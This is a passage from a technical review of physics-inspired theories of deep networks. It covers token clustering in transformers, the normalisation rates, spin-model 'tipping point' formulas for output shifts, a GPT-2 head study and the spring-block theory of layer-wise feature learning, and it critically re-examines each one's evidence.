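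Rigollet uses this *equiangular model* to compare two places to put normalisation. In *post-layer normalisation*, the network rescales a token after adding the attention output to it. The gap ε = 1 − ρ then shrinks at the rate dε/dt ≈ −2ε, so it is proportional to e⁻²ᵗ. In *pre-layer normalisation*, which GPT and LLaMA models use, the network normalises only the copy of the token that enters the attention layer, so the token itself can keep growing. Once the tokens are nearly aligned, each one's length increases by about one unit per unit of time, and a longer token turns less when the same vector is added to it. The gap then shrinks at the rate dε/dt ≈ −2ε/t, so it is proportional to 1/t². Between t = 10 and t = 20, the gap would shrink by a factor of nearly 500 million with post-layer normalisation, but only by a factor of four with pre-layer normalisation.

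This prediction concerns a change an engineer can make, and it explains why deep models benefit from pre-layer normalisation. Rigollet reports measurements of the average cosine in a 512-dimensional transformer with random weights, which agree with the predicted difference in rates. The experiment does not show whether this difference persists after training.

Prompt length has a similar effect. If β stays fixed while the number of tokens n grows, each token's own share of its attention shrinks, and the average of the whole prompt dominates. Raising β compensates for this. Suppose that β = c·ln n, where c is a constant. In the equiangular model, a token gives itself a weight proportional to nᶜ and gives the others a combined weight proportional to (n − 1)nᶜᵖ, where the exponent cᵖ stands for c times ρ. For n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.5, the balance changes as follows:

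| Value of c | Weight a token gives itself | Cosine between two outputs, as n grows without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 per cent | 1 |
| 2 | about 50 per cent | 0.8 |
| 3 | about 99 per cent | 0.5 |

The transition occurs at c = 1/(1 − ρ), which is 2 in this example. A single attention layer makes the tokens in a very long prompt uniform below that value and leaves them almost unchanged above it. Tokens can exchange information without losing their differences only near the transition. Rigollet notes that several long-context systems, including Qwen, already increase the attention scale with the logarithm of prompt length. The theory gives a reason for this practice and a value of c that researchers could test, but it assumes equal angles between tokens and analyses only one layer at a time.

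### Relaxing the assumptions

Several papers add features that the original model left out. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024), by Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, as in GPT. When V is the identity, the tokens still eventually collapse to one point, after a long period in several clusters. That point is the first token's starting position, because the first token attends only to itself and so never moves.

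Random value matrices change the result more. Networks normally start training with such matrices, and Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026) show in *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* that these matrices add a random motion shared by all the tokens. For two tokens, they prove that there is a transition that depends on the interaction strength and the vectors' dimension. On one side of it, the tokens can settle at opposite points of the sphere instead of meeting, an outcome that was unstable in the original model. In their numerical experiments, opposite groups also persisted with more than two tokens. Collapse to a single point therefore occurs with particular value matrices, not in every untrained transformer.

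Other variants also have more than one possible final state. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) analyses a one-dimensional equation in which the attention to the first token changes over time. Under some regularity conditions, every trajectory except at most one ends at +1 or −1. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) forbids tokens from attending to themselves and lets the number of tokens and the dimension grow together. At small β the tokens still become uniform, but the system also has a large family of resting states with many clusters, each containing at least two tokens. Each of these results changes at least one assumption of the original theorem, so they do not contradict it. They show that the theorem's single final cluster is more sensitive to those assumptions than the general tendency to form clusters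 is.

### A test on trained models

The original evidence from a trained network came from one paragraph of Wikipedia. Geshkovski and colleagues passed it through ALBERT XLarge and plotted the cosine similarities between all pairs of tokens. The share of similarities near 1 grew over 24 layers, and grew further when they repeated the shared layer up to 48 times. They did not compare these results with an untrained network.

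A post on LessWrong, a forum without peer review, describes a much broader test. The post is *Part 1* of a planned series of about ten on whether trained transformers form metastable clusters. The test covered four sizes of GPT-2, two of BERT and two of ALBERT, with the ALBERT models running for up to 48 iterations. The prompts included an encyclopaedia article, a letter from 1861, part of the *Iliad*, French prose, Python code and a row of repeated full stops. The test also included versions of GPT-2 large and ALBERT-base with random weights.

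One measure was the share of token pairs with a cosine above 0.9:

| Model | Weights | Share of pairs above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base, 12 iterations | trained | about 0 |
| ALBERT-base, more iterations | trained | about 1 |
| ALBERT-base | random | 1 by about layer 3 |
| ALBERT-xlarge, 48 iterations | trained | below about 0.30 |
| GPT-2 small | trained | about 0.87 to 0.97 |
| GPT-2 large and XL | trained | about 0.01 to 0.16 |
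| GPT-2 large | random | about 0.75 |

*Part 1* reports clustering in every model on every prompt, but this is weak evidence because its clustering program counted as few as two similar tokens as a cluster, and almost any text of several hundred tokens contains some similar pairs. Tokens can also have a high cosine similarity because they all share the same large component. If two tokens share a component of length 3 and each has an unrelated, perpendicular component of length 1, their cosine is 9/10, although everything specific to each token differs. *Part 1* did not subtract the average vector, so a shared component could account for much of the alignment in GPT-2 small. That model can still predict different words after different tokens, so the remaining differences must carry information.

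The comparisons with random weights are more informative. The untrained ALBERT-base collapsed by about layer 3, while the trained version had barely clustered after its usual 12 iterations. The untrained GPT-2 large also clustered much more than the trained one. *Part 1* concludes that collapse is the default for the architecture and that training resists it. Both pairs of models fit this conclusion, but GPT-2 small, BERT and ALBERT-xlarge were not compared with untrained versions, so GPT-2 small's high score may be higher or lower than it was before training. The untrained ALBERT also began with nearly uniform attention, which favours rapid averaging. Testing random weights of the same size as the trained ones would show whether the collapse depends on this initial attention pattern.

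The two untrained models differ in a way that fits the theory. ALBERT uses post-layer normalisation and collapsed almost at once, whereas GPT-2 uses pre-layer normalisation and its score levelled off at about 0.75 over 36 layers. But the models also differ in their masks, depth and weight sharing, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of normalisation. Opposite groups of tokens, as in Fedorov and colleagues' results, could also stop the score from reaching 1, and would produce a second peak at −1 in the distribution of cosines.

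### Falling energy

The particle theory's most specific claim is that the interaction energy should never fall from one layer to the next. Under the simplified equation of motion, it cannot. *Part 1* counted any fall of more than 0.1 per cent between layers as a violation. In every trained model, on every prompt and at every value of β tested, the energy fell at least once, although it ended higher than it started.

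The post's introduction says that the energy generally rose steadily in models with random weights, but its detailed results are mixed. The untrained ALBERT behaved as predicted at β = 0.1 and β = 1, with some violations at higher values. The untrained GPT-2 large violated the prediction on most prompts. Falling energy alone therefore doesn't show that a model has been trained.

These results show that the simplified model poorly predicts the layer-by-layer behaviour of the networks tested. They do not refute the theorem, because the trained networks do not satisfy its conditions. *Part 1* suggests that parts of the trained value matrices push tokens apart, keeping the clusters separate. This is plausible because a negative V causes repulsion in the theory, but feed-forward layers could also push tokens apart. Researchers could test which is responsible by computing the energy before and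 after each component of a layer, or by editing the value matrices and checking whether the clusters merge.

The post also claims to refute a prediction that tokens collapse faster in higher dimensions, because they collapse more slowly in ALBERT-xlarge than in the smaller ALBERT-base. But the theorem it cites shows only that tokens eventually collapse in three or more dimensions, and gives no rate. The post proposes that the speed of collapse depends instead on the *spectral radius* of V, the size of its largest eigenvalue. This proposal is based on a handful of models that differ in many ways, so the relationship needs testing on new models, or by rescaling V in one model.

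### Do trained clusters last?

Evidence for metastability in trained networks is also incomplete. In one run of trained ALBERT-base over 48 iterations, a program that tracked clusters from layer to layer found about 287 clusters and 57 mergers. The clusters lasted about five layers on average and 27 at most. The mergers and the few long-lived clusters resemble what the theory describes, but most clusters were brief.

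The theory requires clusters to last much longer than they take to form. *Part 1* tried to measure the ratio of these times but withheld the values as unreliable. Its method counted any flat stretch as a stable state, including the stretch after all the tokens had merged. As a result, the untrained ALBERT, whose tokens had merged by layer 3 and then stopped changing, seemed to strongly confirm the theory. A fair test would exclude the layers after the tokens have merged and check whether clusters last exponentially longer as β increases.

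The attention patterns gave a more convincing sign of learning. *Part 1* measured how close each head's pattern comes to dividing the tokens into groups that don't attend to one another. Zero means complete separation, and values near 1 mean thorough mixing. Some heads in trained ALBERT had low values, while all the heads in untrained ALBERT had values around 0.97. Trained GPT-2 also had low values, but so did untrained GPT-2, because preventing tokens from attending to later ones is enough to produce low values. The post therefore suspended its claim about GPT-2. In ALBERT, training appears to create heads that keep groups of tokens apart, a structure absent from the simplified theory.

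### A default that training resists

If untrained transformers tend to make tokens uniform and training counteracts this, the particle theory explains a tendency that training has to overcome. It helps explain why very deep attention networks risk losing information and why the form of normalisation matters. It does not explain why a trained model answers a question correctly, and it could not do so with Q, K and V fixed at the identity, because everything an attention head learns in training is in those matrices.

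Geshkovski and colleagues do suggest a link to the task by treating the final distribution of tokens as representing the probabilities of the next word, with each cluster corresponding to a likely outcome. But GPT-style models predict the next word from the last token's vector alone, so three clusters among a prompt's tokens do not mean that three words are likely to come next.

To explain as much as the particles of the density classifier do, the theory would have to predict which tokens in a given text will merge and how the model's output would change if two clusters were kept apart. *Part 1* reports that the stable groups in trained models mostly contain related tokens rather than repeats of one token, so the clusters may matter to the computation. But it reports no experiment that moved or merged clusters to see whether the output changed.

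Theorists have begun to include training. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (2026) analyses how gradient descent changes the tokens' motion, instead of fixing the weights in advance. It derives three phases across the depth of the network. In the first, attention pulls the tokens towards a clustered state, and training then allows them to escape. This matches the general pattern in the forum experiments. The analysis covers a single training step and, under further conditions, weights that minimise the training loss, so it does not yet account for the full training of a language model.

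### Collapse without particles

Yihe Dong, Jean-Baptiste Cordonnier and Andreas Loukas had already proved in 2021, without treating tokens as particles, that networks made only of attention layers suffer *rank collapse*. The *rank* of a set of vectors is the number of independent directions needed to describe them, and it falls to one when all the tokens become the same. The basic reason is that repeated averaging removes differences. If two tokens have the values 0 and 1, and each is replaced by an average with a weight of 0.6 on itself and 0.4 on the other, their values become 0.4 and 0.6. The difference falls from 1 to 0.2, then to 0.04 and 0.008 in the next two rounds. In real attention, the weights also become more equal as the tokens become more alike, which speeds up the collapse.

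This simpler argument predicts much of what the forum test found in untrained ALBERT, whose attention is close to plain averaging. The collapse is therefore little evidence for the particle description specifically. Dong and colleagues' result applies to attention without residual connections, which add each token's old vector to the layer's output. They found that these connections counteract the collapse. In the particle theory, which includes residual connections, tokens can still collapse, though more slowly, if the value matrix is attractive.

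It also adds the long-lived clusters, the estimate of their number, the rates for different kinds of normalisation and the threshold for long prompts. A mathematician could derive all of these without the physics vocabulary, as with the threshold for Hopfield's memory, but researchers on synchronisation and interacting particles had already developed the methods and proved some of the theorems. Only the normalisation rates come with a measurement in a transformer, one with random weights.

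## Attention as a system of spins

A second physics-style description of transformers concerns how a text changes as the model adds each token. In *Capturing AI's Attention*, Huo and Johnson (2025) treat each token as a spin and an attention head as a small magnetic system. In later papers, they use this picture to derive a formula for the *tipping point*, when an answer switches from good content to bad. The formula is correct for a single simplified head, but ordinary arithmetic gives the same result, and the evidence that the formula applies to full language models is weak.

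### Translating a head into spins

The simplest version is one attention head with no other components. Each token's score is the dot product of its vector with the last token's vector, and the head averages the vectors using the softmax of these scores as weights. The next token is the one whose vector has the largest dot product with this average. Huo and Johnson translate each step into physics:

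| Attention head | Spin system |
|---|---|
| a token's vector | a spin |
| minus the dot product of two token vectors | the interaction energy of two spins |
| the softmax of the scores | Boltzmann probabilities at temperature 1 |
| the weighted average of the token vectors | the average magnetisation, N |
| minus the dot product of N with a candidate token | the energy level of that candidate |

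In a real attention head, the energy of tokens j and i is −Sⱼ W Sᵢᵀ, where W combines the learned query and key matrices. The spin description is exact for any W, even a random one, so its exactness is not evidence that a head behaves like a magnet. The softmax "energies" of an output layer have the same limitation.

The translation also changes what some of the physics terms mean. In a magnet, a thermal average covers the possible arrangements of the fluctuating spins. The vectors in an attention head stay fixed while the head calculates its output, so the average covers only the choice of which token to pair with the last one. Two spins in a magnet share a single interaction energy, whereas the learned matrices can give token 1 a high score for token 2 and token 2 a low score for token 1.

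Huo and Johnson first illustrated the theory with a vocabulary of four tokens, A, B, C and D, whose vectors have lengths of about 0.37, 0.73, 1.05 and 1.52. Starting from the prompt ACB, the head produces D over and over. They offer this as an explanation of why language models repeat themselves, because each new D pulls the average further towards D. But D's vector is so long that its dot product with each of the four vectors is larger than any other token's, so the head would produce D with any attention weights.

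### The tipping-point formula

A more interesting case is an answer that starts well and then changes. *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) gives a formula for this, and *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) works through an example. A stands for a neutral prompt, B for good content and D for bad content. Each letter can represent a single token or a group of phrases with similar meanings.

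If the prompt consists of tokens P, the number of Bs before the first D is

n* = Σ_P (P·B − P·D) exp(P·B) / [(B·D − B·B) exp(B·B)]

rounded up to the next whole number. The formula assumes that the model always picks the highest-scoring token, that the first choice is B, and that B·D is greater than B·B.

The vectors in the example are A = (0.383, −0.321, 0), B = (0.820, 0, 0) and D = (0.866, 0.500, 0). Their dot products are:

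- A·B = 0.314
- A·D = 0.171
- B·B = 0.672
- B·D = 0.710

For the prompt A, the numerator is (0.314 − 0.171) × e^0.314, or about 0.196. The denominator is (0.710 − 0.672) × e^0.672, or about 0.074. Dividing gives 2.65, which rounds up to 3, so the head produces ABBBDDD and continues with D.

### The same result from dot products

The word "spin" isn't needed to derive this. After the head has produced n Bs, the last token is B. The head gives A a weight proportional to exp(A·B) and gives each B a weight proportional to exp(B·B). To find out whether D beats B, we take the dot product of the weighted average with D − B. Leaving out the total weight, which doesn't affect the sign, the result is

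exp(A·B)(A·D − A·B) + n exp(B·B)(B·D − B·B)

The first term is negative and favours B, while the second is positive and favours D. D overtakes B when the sum becomes positive, and solving for n gives Johnson and Huo's formula.

The calculation is like a weighted vote. The prompt contributes 0.196 in favour of B, and each B contributes 0.074 in favour of D:

| Bs so far | Total for B | Total for D | Next token |
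|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.196 | 0.074 | B |
| 2 | 0.196 | 0.148 | B |
| 3 | 0.196 | 0.222 | D |

This also makes the effect of changing the prompt easy to see. Johnson and Huo add a fourth token, C = (0, 0, 0.5), and calculate n* = 6 for the prompt ACCA. C is perpendicular to B and D, so it contributes nothing to either side. The second A doubles the total for B, which doubles n* from 2.65 to 5.29 before rounding up.

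Replacing the physics terms with their definitions therefore loses nothing in the derivation, which takes only one line of algebra. For Hopfield's memory, by contrast, physicists needed methods from the study of spin glasses to calculate when recall fails. Johnson and Huo's own later summary, *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* (2026), describes the mechanism as a competition driven by dot products within a single effective head.

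The spin vocabulary can even be misleading. In the standard model of a magnet whose spins can point in any direction, all spins have the same length. If B and D have the same length, B·D can never be greater than B·B, so a run of Bs would never tip to D. The example works because D has length 1 and B has length 0.82. If we stretch B to length 1, B·D becomes 0.866 and B·B becomes 1, so the head produces B forever.

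In plainer terms, the condition is that a text of only Bs must favour D as the next token. The prompt delays the switch to D until there are enough Bs to outweigh the prompt. This could happen in a real language model, where the vectors used to score candidate tokens can differ in length.

### From one head to a full model

Johnson and Huo call the formula "essentially exact", which is true of the bare head. They also write that it can be used for "any current or future ChatGPT-like AI", a much larger claim because full models have many heads and layers, as well as residual connections, normalisation and feed-forward layers.

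Small changes to the head change how many Bs it produces before tipping to D. Standard attention divides each score by the square root of the number of dimensions. Johnson and Huo say that this scaling doesn't affect their conclusions, and tipping does still occur. But in the three-dimensional example, it raises n* from 2.65 to 3.08, so the head produces four Bs instead of three. If we leave out the scaling and add a residual connection, D narrowly wins after a single B.

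For models with many layers, the September 2025 paper argues only that the likelihood of tipping should be "very crudely similar" to that in a single head. It also proposes that layers can amplify tipping by drawing good and bad tokens into large clusters. It predicts that a giant cluster forms at about layer N/(2F), where N is the number of tokens and F is their average interaction. For a 1,000-token prompt in a 100-layer model, F would have to be greater than 5 for the cluster to form before the last layer. Johnson and Huo compare the theory with a numerical simulation, so the prediction still needs a test in a trained model. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) develops the idea of merging and splitting groups into a method for forecasting shifts in a model's behaviour.

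Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, acknowledge the "massive over-simplifications" of their earlier single-head model and replace it with a theory for any number of layers. In a model with only attention and residual connections, the layers transform the token vectors through an ordered product of matrices, which is exact once the attention weights in each layer are known. To obtain a tipping condition, they again set the learned matrices to the identity and reduce the text to A, B and D.

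In this version, the model tips when the prompt's share of the last token's vector falls below a critical value, which is about 21 per cent for the vectors above. The bare head gives the prompt 26 per cent of its attention after two Bs and 19 per cent after three, so it tips after the third. Adding layers increases the prompt's share and delays the tipping. In the simplified model, the delay stops growing after a few layers because each token ends up attending almost entirely to itself.

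### Tests on small language models

In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, Johnson and Huo (2026) tested the one-head formula on six language models with 124 million to 410 million parameters. For each topic, they wrote six good phrases and six bad ones, such as that the Earth is round or that it is flat. B was the average vector of the good phrases in the model's second-to-last layer, and D was the average vector of the bad ones. They gave each model a prompt, let it generate one token, and checked whether the average vector of the text so far had a larger dot product with B or D. If the dot product with D was larger, they predicted that the model would tip immediately. Otherwise, they used the formula to calculate the delay before tipping.

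There were 18 combinations of model and prompt, not counting factual controls. One measure of the actual tipping point was the first step at which the text's average vector favoured D. This measure uses the same layer, phrases and dot products as the prediction, so some agreement is built in.

For a second, more independent measure, Johnson and Huo generated 300 tokens for each combination and had Claude, another language model, label every sentence as good or bad. Their own labels agreed with Claude's. In 16 of the 18 cases, the two measures agreed on whether bad content appeared. Both disagreements involved negation, as in "The Earth is not flat", where the vector looked bad although the sentence was true.

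Johnson and Huo's p-value of 0.0007 for this result uses coin tossing as the baseline. Always predicting immediate tipping would have been right in 13 of the 18 cases. If we use this 72 per cent success rate as the baseline instead, the probability of getting at least 16 right is about 0.09. This calculation still assumes that the cases are independent, although the models answered the same prompts. The "bad" category also included off-topic or garbled sentences, which small models often produce from the start.

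The test therefore provides little evidence about the most distinctive prediction, the number of good outputs before the first bad one. In a separate comparison, Johnson and Huo left out two borderline cases and found that the formula correctly separated immediate from delayed tipping in 15 of the remaining 16, but most of those cases were immediate. A stronger test would use many prompts with delays of different lengths and compare the predicted delays with those found when people who did not know the predictions labelled the sentences.

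The July 2026 paper added Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, and reported correctly distinguishing immediate from delayed tipping in 19 of 21 cases. Its main comparison again uses dot products in the hidden layers to decide when a model has tipped. Adding a larger model broadens the test but doesn't remove this overlap.

Huo and Johnson also intervened in GPT-2. Using 360 prompts, they forced every token in one layer at a time to attend only to itself, and measured how much this changed the lengths of the repeating cycles in the output. Changing layers with widely spread attention often caused the model to repeat a single token, while changing layers with concentrated attention had less effect. This is useful evidence about what those layers do. But the theory's "disorder" is the ordinary entropy of the attention weights, and it is not surprising that turning off a layer's mixing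 matters less when the layer mixes little information between tokens.

### One head out of 144

Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025) carried out the best-known independent test in *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*. They wrote 20 short factual prompts for GPT-2, each with a correct and an incorrect next word. For example, the options for "The capital of France is Paris. The capital of Germany is" were "Berlin" and "Rome". They used the spin theory to calculate how strongly each of GPT-2's 144 heads favoured the correct word, then compared this with the difference between the two words' logits in the full model.

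Bhattacharjee and Lee measured a correlation of about −0.70 in one head, number 5 in layer 3, but the abstract describes it as a strong negative correlation across 144 heads and 20 prompts, with a p-value below 0.001. They picked this head because it had the strongest relationship, and they used the same 20 prompts to choose it and to measure its correlation.

The reported r² of 0.478 corresponds to a correlation of −0.69. For a single head chosen in advance, this gives a p-value of about 0.0007. Multiplying by 144 to allow for the search across heads gives about 0.1. If the heads were independent, chance alone would therefore produce a correlation this strong in at least one head roughly one time in ten. Reducing that risk of a false discovery to 5 per cent would require a correlation of at least 0.72 in magnitude. The relationship may be real, but these data don't establish it. The simplest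 check would be to measure this one head on 20 new prompts, where a correlation stronger than about −0.44 would be significant.

Even if the correlation held up, it would not specifically support the spin theory. For candidate words A and B, Bhattacharjee and Lee calculate

ΔL = N_proj · (S_A − S_B)

where N_proj is the head's output after it returns to the residual stream, and S_A and S_B are the words' vectors. Interpretability researchers already calculate the same kind of quantity under the name *direct logit attribution*. Because a transformer adds the outputs of its components together, its final logits are approximately a sum of contributions from each one. The dot product of a head's output with the difference between two words' output vectors gives that head's direct contribution. If the contribution is +0.5, the head raises the first word's logit by 0.5 relative to the second word's.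 GPT-2 uses the same vectors for input and output words, so the two formulas match.

Direct logit attribution normally uses the head's output while the full model is running, and rescales it to account for the final normalisation. Bhattacharjee and Lee's spin formula starts from the raw word vectors, even for heads in later layers. In the running model, those heads receive vectors that earlier layers have already changed. The formula therefore gives a rougher estimate of what a head contributes, and a correlation between that estimate and the model's output doesn't show that the head helps to cause the output.

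To test for causation, they switched off individual heads on one prompt, "Lions are carnivores. Cows are". GPT-2 wrongly gave "omnivores" a higher probability than "herbivores", with a logit difference of −0.85. Switching off the selected head changed this only to −0.88. Switching off head 0 in layer 0, a control with a low correlation, changed it to −1.72. Switching off the selected head therefore cut the odds of "herbivores" relative to "omnivores" by about 3 per cent, while switching off the control cut them by about 58 per cent.

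The reported experiment doesn't support the abstract's claim that switching off the heads that best fit the theory produced the expected shifts and confirmed "a causal link". In the main text, Bhattacharjee and Lee acknowledge that the selected head had minimal effect on the prompt tested, and suggest that its influence varies with context. Testing that would require switching off the head on all 20 prompts and checking whether the size and direction of each change matched the prediction.

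They also varied GPT-2's temperature setting from 0.1 to 2.5. The average entropy of the next-token distribution rose from about 0.2 to 14 bits, which they take as evidence that the setting acts like physical temperature. But the softmax formula alone guarantees that entropy rises with temperature for any list of unequal logits.

The paper (Bhattacharjee and Lee, 2026) appeared in *Physical Review E* in January 2026. Its general approach, extracting a quantity from a trained model and then intervening, is a good way to test a physics-style description. The same experiment could show whether the spin theory adds anything if the head were chosen in advance and the results were compared with ordinary direct logit attribution.

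### The "physical transformer"

In *Physical Transformer*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) extend the spin picture to other parts of a transformer. They model attention as interactions between spins, and they model feed-forward layers as a *bath*, meaning surroundings that exchange energy with the spins. The bath pulls each spin towards a target, defined as the direction of the feed-forward layer's output. This part of the theory mostly restates what the layer computes, so it doesn't independently predict the layer's behaviour.

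They also propose a new architecture whose internal states follow equations from mechanics. They test parts of this proposal on three toy problems, but not on a language model.

In the first problem, a point moves along a line from 2 to 0. The proposed planner makes the trip in one jump at a cost of 1.0, while a baseline takes five equal steps at a cost of 3.4. Each step adds the average height of a curve at its two ends to the cost, without multiplying by the step's length, so the cost favours a single jump whatever the merits of the planner. The second problem compares three steps that each halve a number with six that each multiply it by 0.6. The six steps reduce the number further, but at a higher total cost.

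The third simulates a *harmonic oscillator*, such as a frictionless weight on a spring. After 1,000 steps, a method designed to respect the system's energy has an error of 0.042, compared with 144 for the basic forward Euler method. With a step size of 0.1, forward Euler multiplies the size of the oscillation by √1.01 at each step, so after 1,000 steps the oscillation is about 145 times its correct size. This is a good reason to use the first method to simulate springs, but it isn't evidence about how transformers process language.

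### What the spin picture has contributed

Huo and Johnson's work did draw attention to the useful question of why a model's output can change suddenly when nothing random happens during generation. Their simplest example gives a possible answer, which is that the text a model has already produced can gradually outweigh the prompt, even if each new piece looks harmless. The formula also suggests ways to intervene, such as adding text that favours B to delay the switch. These ideas could guide experiments on real models even if researchers drop the spin vocabulary.

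An earlier mapping of attention to spins went further by using established methods from physics to calculate something new. *Mapping of attention mechanisms to a generalized Potts model* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) studies a single attention layer that learns to fill in a hidden word from the words around it. A *Potts model* is like an Ising model, except that each spin can take one of several values, or "colours", instead of only up or down. In the mapping, each position in a sentence is a spin and each possible word is a colour.

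If Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the interaction between positions i and j, and U(a, b) measures how well colours a and b go together, the probability that the hidden spin i has colour a is proportional to

exp(Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ U(a, sⱼ))

where sⱼ is the colour at position j. Suppose U is 1 for matching colours and 0 otherwise. If the hidden spin interacts with a red spin at strength 1.5 and a blue spin at strength 1, its probabilities of being red, blue or green are about 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12.

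Rende and colleagues showed that the attention layer computes probabilities of exactly this form if its attention weights depend only on the positions of the words. Training the layer to predict hidden words is then equivalent to a known method for inferring a Potts model's interactions from examples. This mapping let them use the replica method, as physicists had for Hopfield's memory, to calculate the layer's average error on new data in an idealised setting.

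The exact result requires the attention weights to be the same for every sentence. This is a major restriction, because in an ordinary transformer the weight between the third and seventh words depends on what those words are. The result also covers only one layer. Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, address part of what the result leaves out by analysing when a single attention layer can learn to pick out a few tokens that carry a weak signal.

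## Layers as blocks joined by springs

The particle and spin descriptions of transformers start from a network's equations, even if they simplify them heavily. The spring-block theory starts from a pattern in measurements. In *A spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024, published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2025), Shi, Pan and Dokmanić compare a network's layers to a chain of blocks joined by springs and dragged across a rough surface. They argue that the two behave alike, but they do not derive the chain from the network.

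### The law of data separation

The pattern concerns classifiers, networks that sort inputs such as images into classes. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, measured how well each layer separates the classes. They compute two matrices from a layer's activations: SS_w, which describes how far examples lie from the average of their own class, and SS_b, which describes how far the class averages lie from the overall average. The *separation fuzziness* is

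D = Tr(SS_w SS_b⁺)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries and SS_b⁺ is a substitute for the inverse, which SS_b usually lacks. With only one activation, D is the variance within classes divided by the variance between them. Suppose a layer places two cats at 0 and 4 and two dogs at 6 and 10. The variance within classes is 4 and the variance between them is 9, so D is 0.44. If the next layer moves the cats to 1 and 3 and the dogs to 7 and 9, D falls to 0.11.

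According to the law, each layer of a well-trained classifier multiplies D by about the same factor ρ, so that D after l layers is roughly ρˡ times its original value. In one 20-layer network, ρ was 0.818, which halves the fuzziness about every three and a half layers:

| Layers passed | Fuzziness relative to the input | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.37 | −1.0 |
| 10 | 0.13 | −2.0 |
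| 15 | 0.05 | −3.0 |

The fuzziness itself falls by less and less, but its logarithm falls in equal steps.

He and Su trained networks with 4, 8 and 20 layers on small pictures of clothing, using three training methods. Across the nine combinations, the correlation between the layer number and the logarithm of D ranged from −0.997 to −1.000. These values are weaker evidence of a straight line than they seem, because a curved line can also have a correlation close to −1. If the logarithm fell by 0.85, 1.00 and 1.15 between successive layers of a 4-layer network, the correlation would still be −0.998.

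Training produces the pattern. Before training, the fuzziness may rise from layer to layer, and in the 20-layer network the equal steps began to appear only after about 100 passes through the data. But for most experiments He and Su tried five or seven learning rates and kept the model that fitted the law best. The law disappeared without *batch normalisation*, which rescales activations using averages over a group of examples. It was less clear in ResNet18, a deeper image network, and did not seem to hold in the language model BERT. He and Su left open what mechanism produces the law.

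### From layers to springs

In the spring-block theory, a wall holds one end of the chain and someone pulls the other end. The wall end corresponds to the network's input and the pulled end to its output.

| Chain | Network |
|---|---|
| a spring | a layer |
| the spring's extension | the layer's reduction in the logarithm of fuzziness |
| friction under the blocks | nonlinearity |
| random shaking | noise during training |

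The first two rows are mostly redescription. The layers' reductions add up to the total reduction in any network, trained or not, just as the springs' extensions add up to the chain's total extension. But the rows for friction and noise contain claims that could be false.

Suppose a chain of blocks is joined to a wall by five identical springs of stiffness 1, and someone slowly pulls the free end until the springs' total extension is 5. Without friction, each spring extends by 1. If friction resists each block with a force of 0.2, a block slides forward only when the spring ahead pulls 0.2 harder than the spring behind. The extensions, starting from the wall, are then 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. This resembles a network in which the deep layers, those nearest the output, do most of the separating.

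Shaking makes the blocks slip, which evens out the extensions. If friction is equal in both directions, shaking never makes the springs near the wall extend further than the others. Yet in some noisy networks, the layers nearest the input account for most of the separation between classes. To reproduce this, Shi and colleagues make friction depend on direction.

In the example, suppose friction resists forward slides with a force of 0.2 and backward slides with 0.4. A block that keeps slipping both ways now gets an average push of 0.1 towards the pulled end, so the spring behind it must pull 0.1 harder than the spring in front. The extensions settle near 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. Over a fixed time, gentle shaking leaves the chain close to its first arrangement, while stronger shaking takes it through the even arrangement to these extensions.

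### Noise against nonlinearity

Shi and colleagues trained networks with different amounts of nonlinearity and noise, and plotted which layers separated the data most. Researchers can vary the nonlinearity gradually by using "leaky" units, which multiply negative numbers by a slope between 0 and 1 instead of replacing them with zero. A unit with a slope of 1 is linear. Noise can come from *dropout*, in which training ignores a random subset of units at each step, or from a high learning rate, which makes the weights fluctuate.

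In strongly nonlinear networks with little noise, the deep layers learned the most. Shi and colleagues connect this to the "lazy" regime, in which most weights barely move. More noise spread the learning evenly across the layers, and still more shifted it to the shallow layers. The chain of blocks and springs goes through the same sequence as it is shaken harder.

The best evidence for the theory is that dropout and the learning rate produce similar diagrams even though they act on the network in different ways. If both have the same effect on the layers, a theory that describes them with a single quantity called "noise" may capture something real. But the pattern broke down when Shi and colleagues varied the learning rate on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and on larger datasets some of the separation curves were wavy instead of straight or smoothly bowed.

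### Sorting the analogy

The philosopher Mary Hesse offered a way to judge such comparisons in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). Her standard example compares gas molecules to billiard balls. Both move and collide, which is the *positive* analogy. Billiard balls have colours and molecules do not, which is part of the *negative* analogy. The *neutral* analogy consists of properties that scientists cannot yet place in either group. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scientists use a model with a strong positive analogy to investigate the neutral part. Bohr's model of the atom worked for hydrogen, for example, but some of its neutral analogies turned out to be negative in atoms with more than one electron.

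For the spring-block theory, the positive analogy includes the order of the three regimes and the way moderate noise evens out separation across layers. Some of the other agreement comes from fitting. Shi and colleagues show that the chain can reproduce how separation develops during training, but they chose the spring parameters to produce similar curves, so the match shows that the chain is flexible enough to fit these networks, not that it would have predicted their behaviour. The direction-dependent friction has a similar weakness, since a chain with equal friction in both directions could not produce the regime in which shallow layers do most of the separation.

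A chain of blocks and springs differs from a neural network in many ways. A block is subject to forces only from the springs next to it, whereas gradient descent adjusts each layer using information from the whole network. The chain also has nothing that corresponds to a layer's width.

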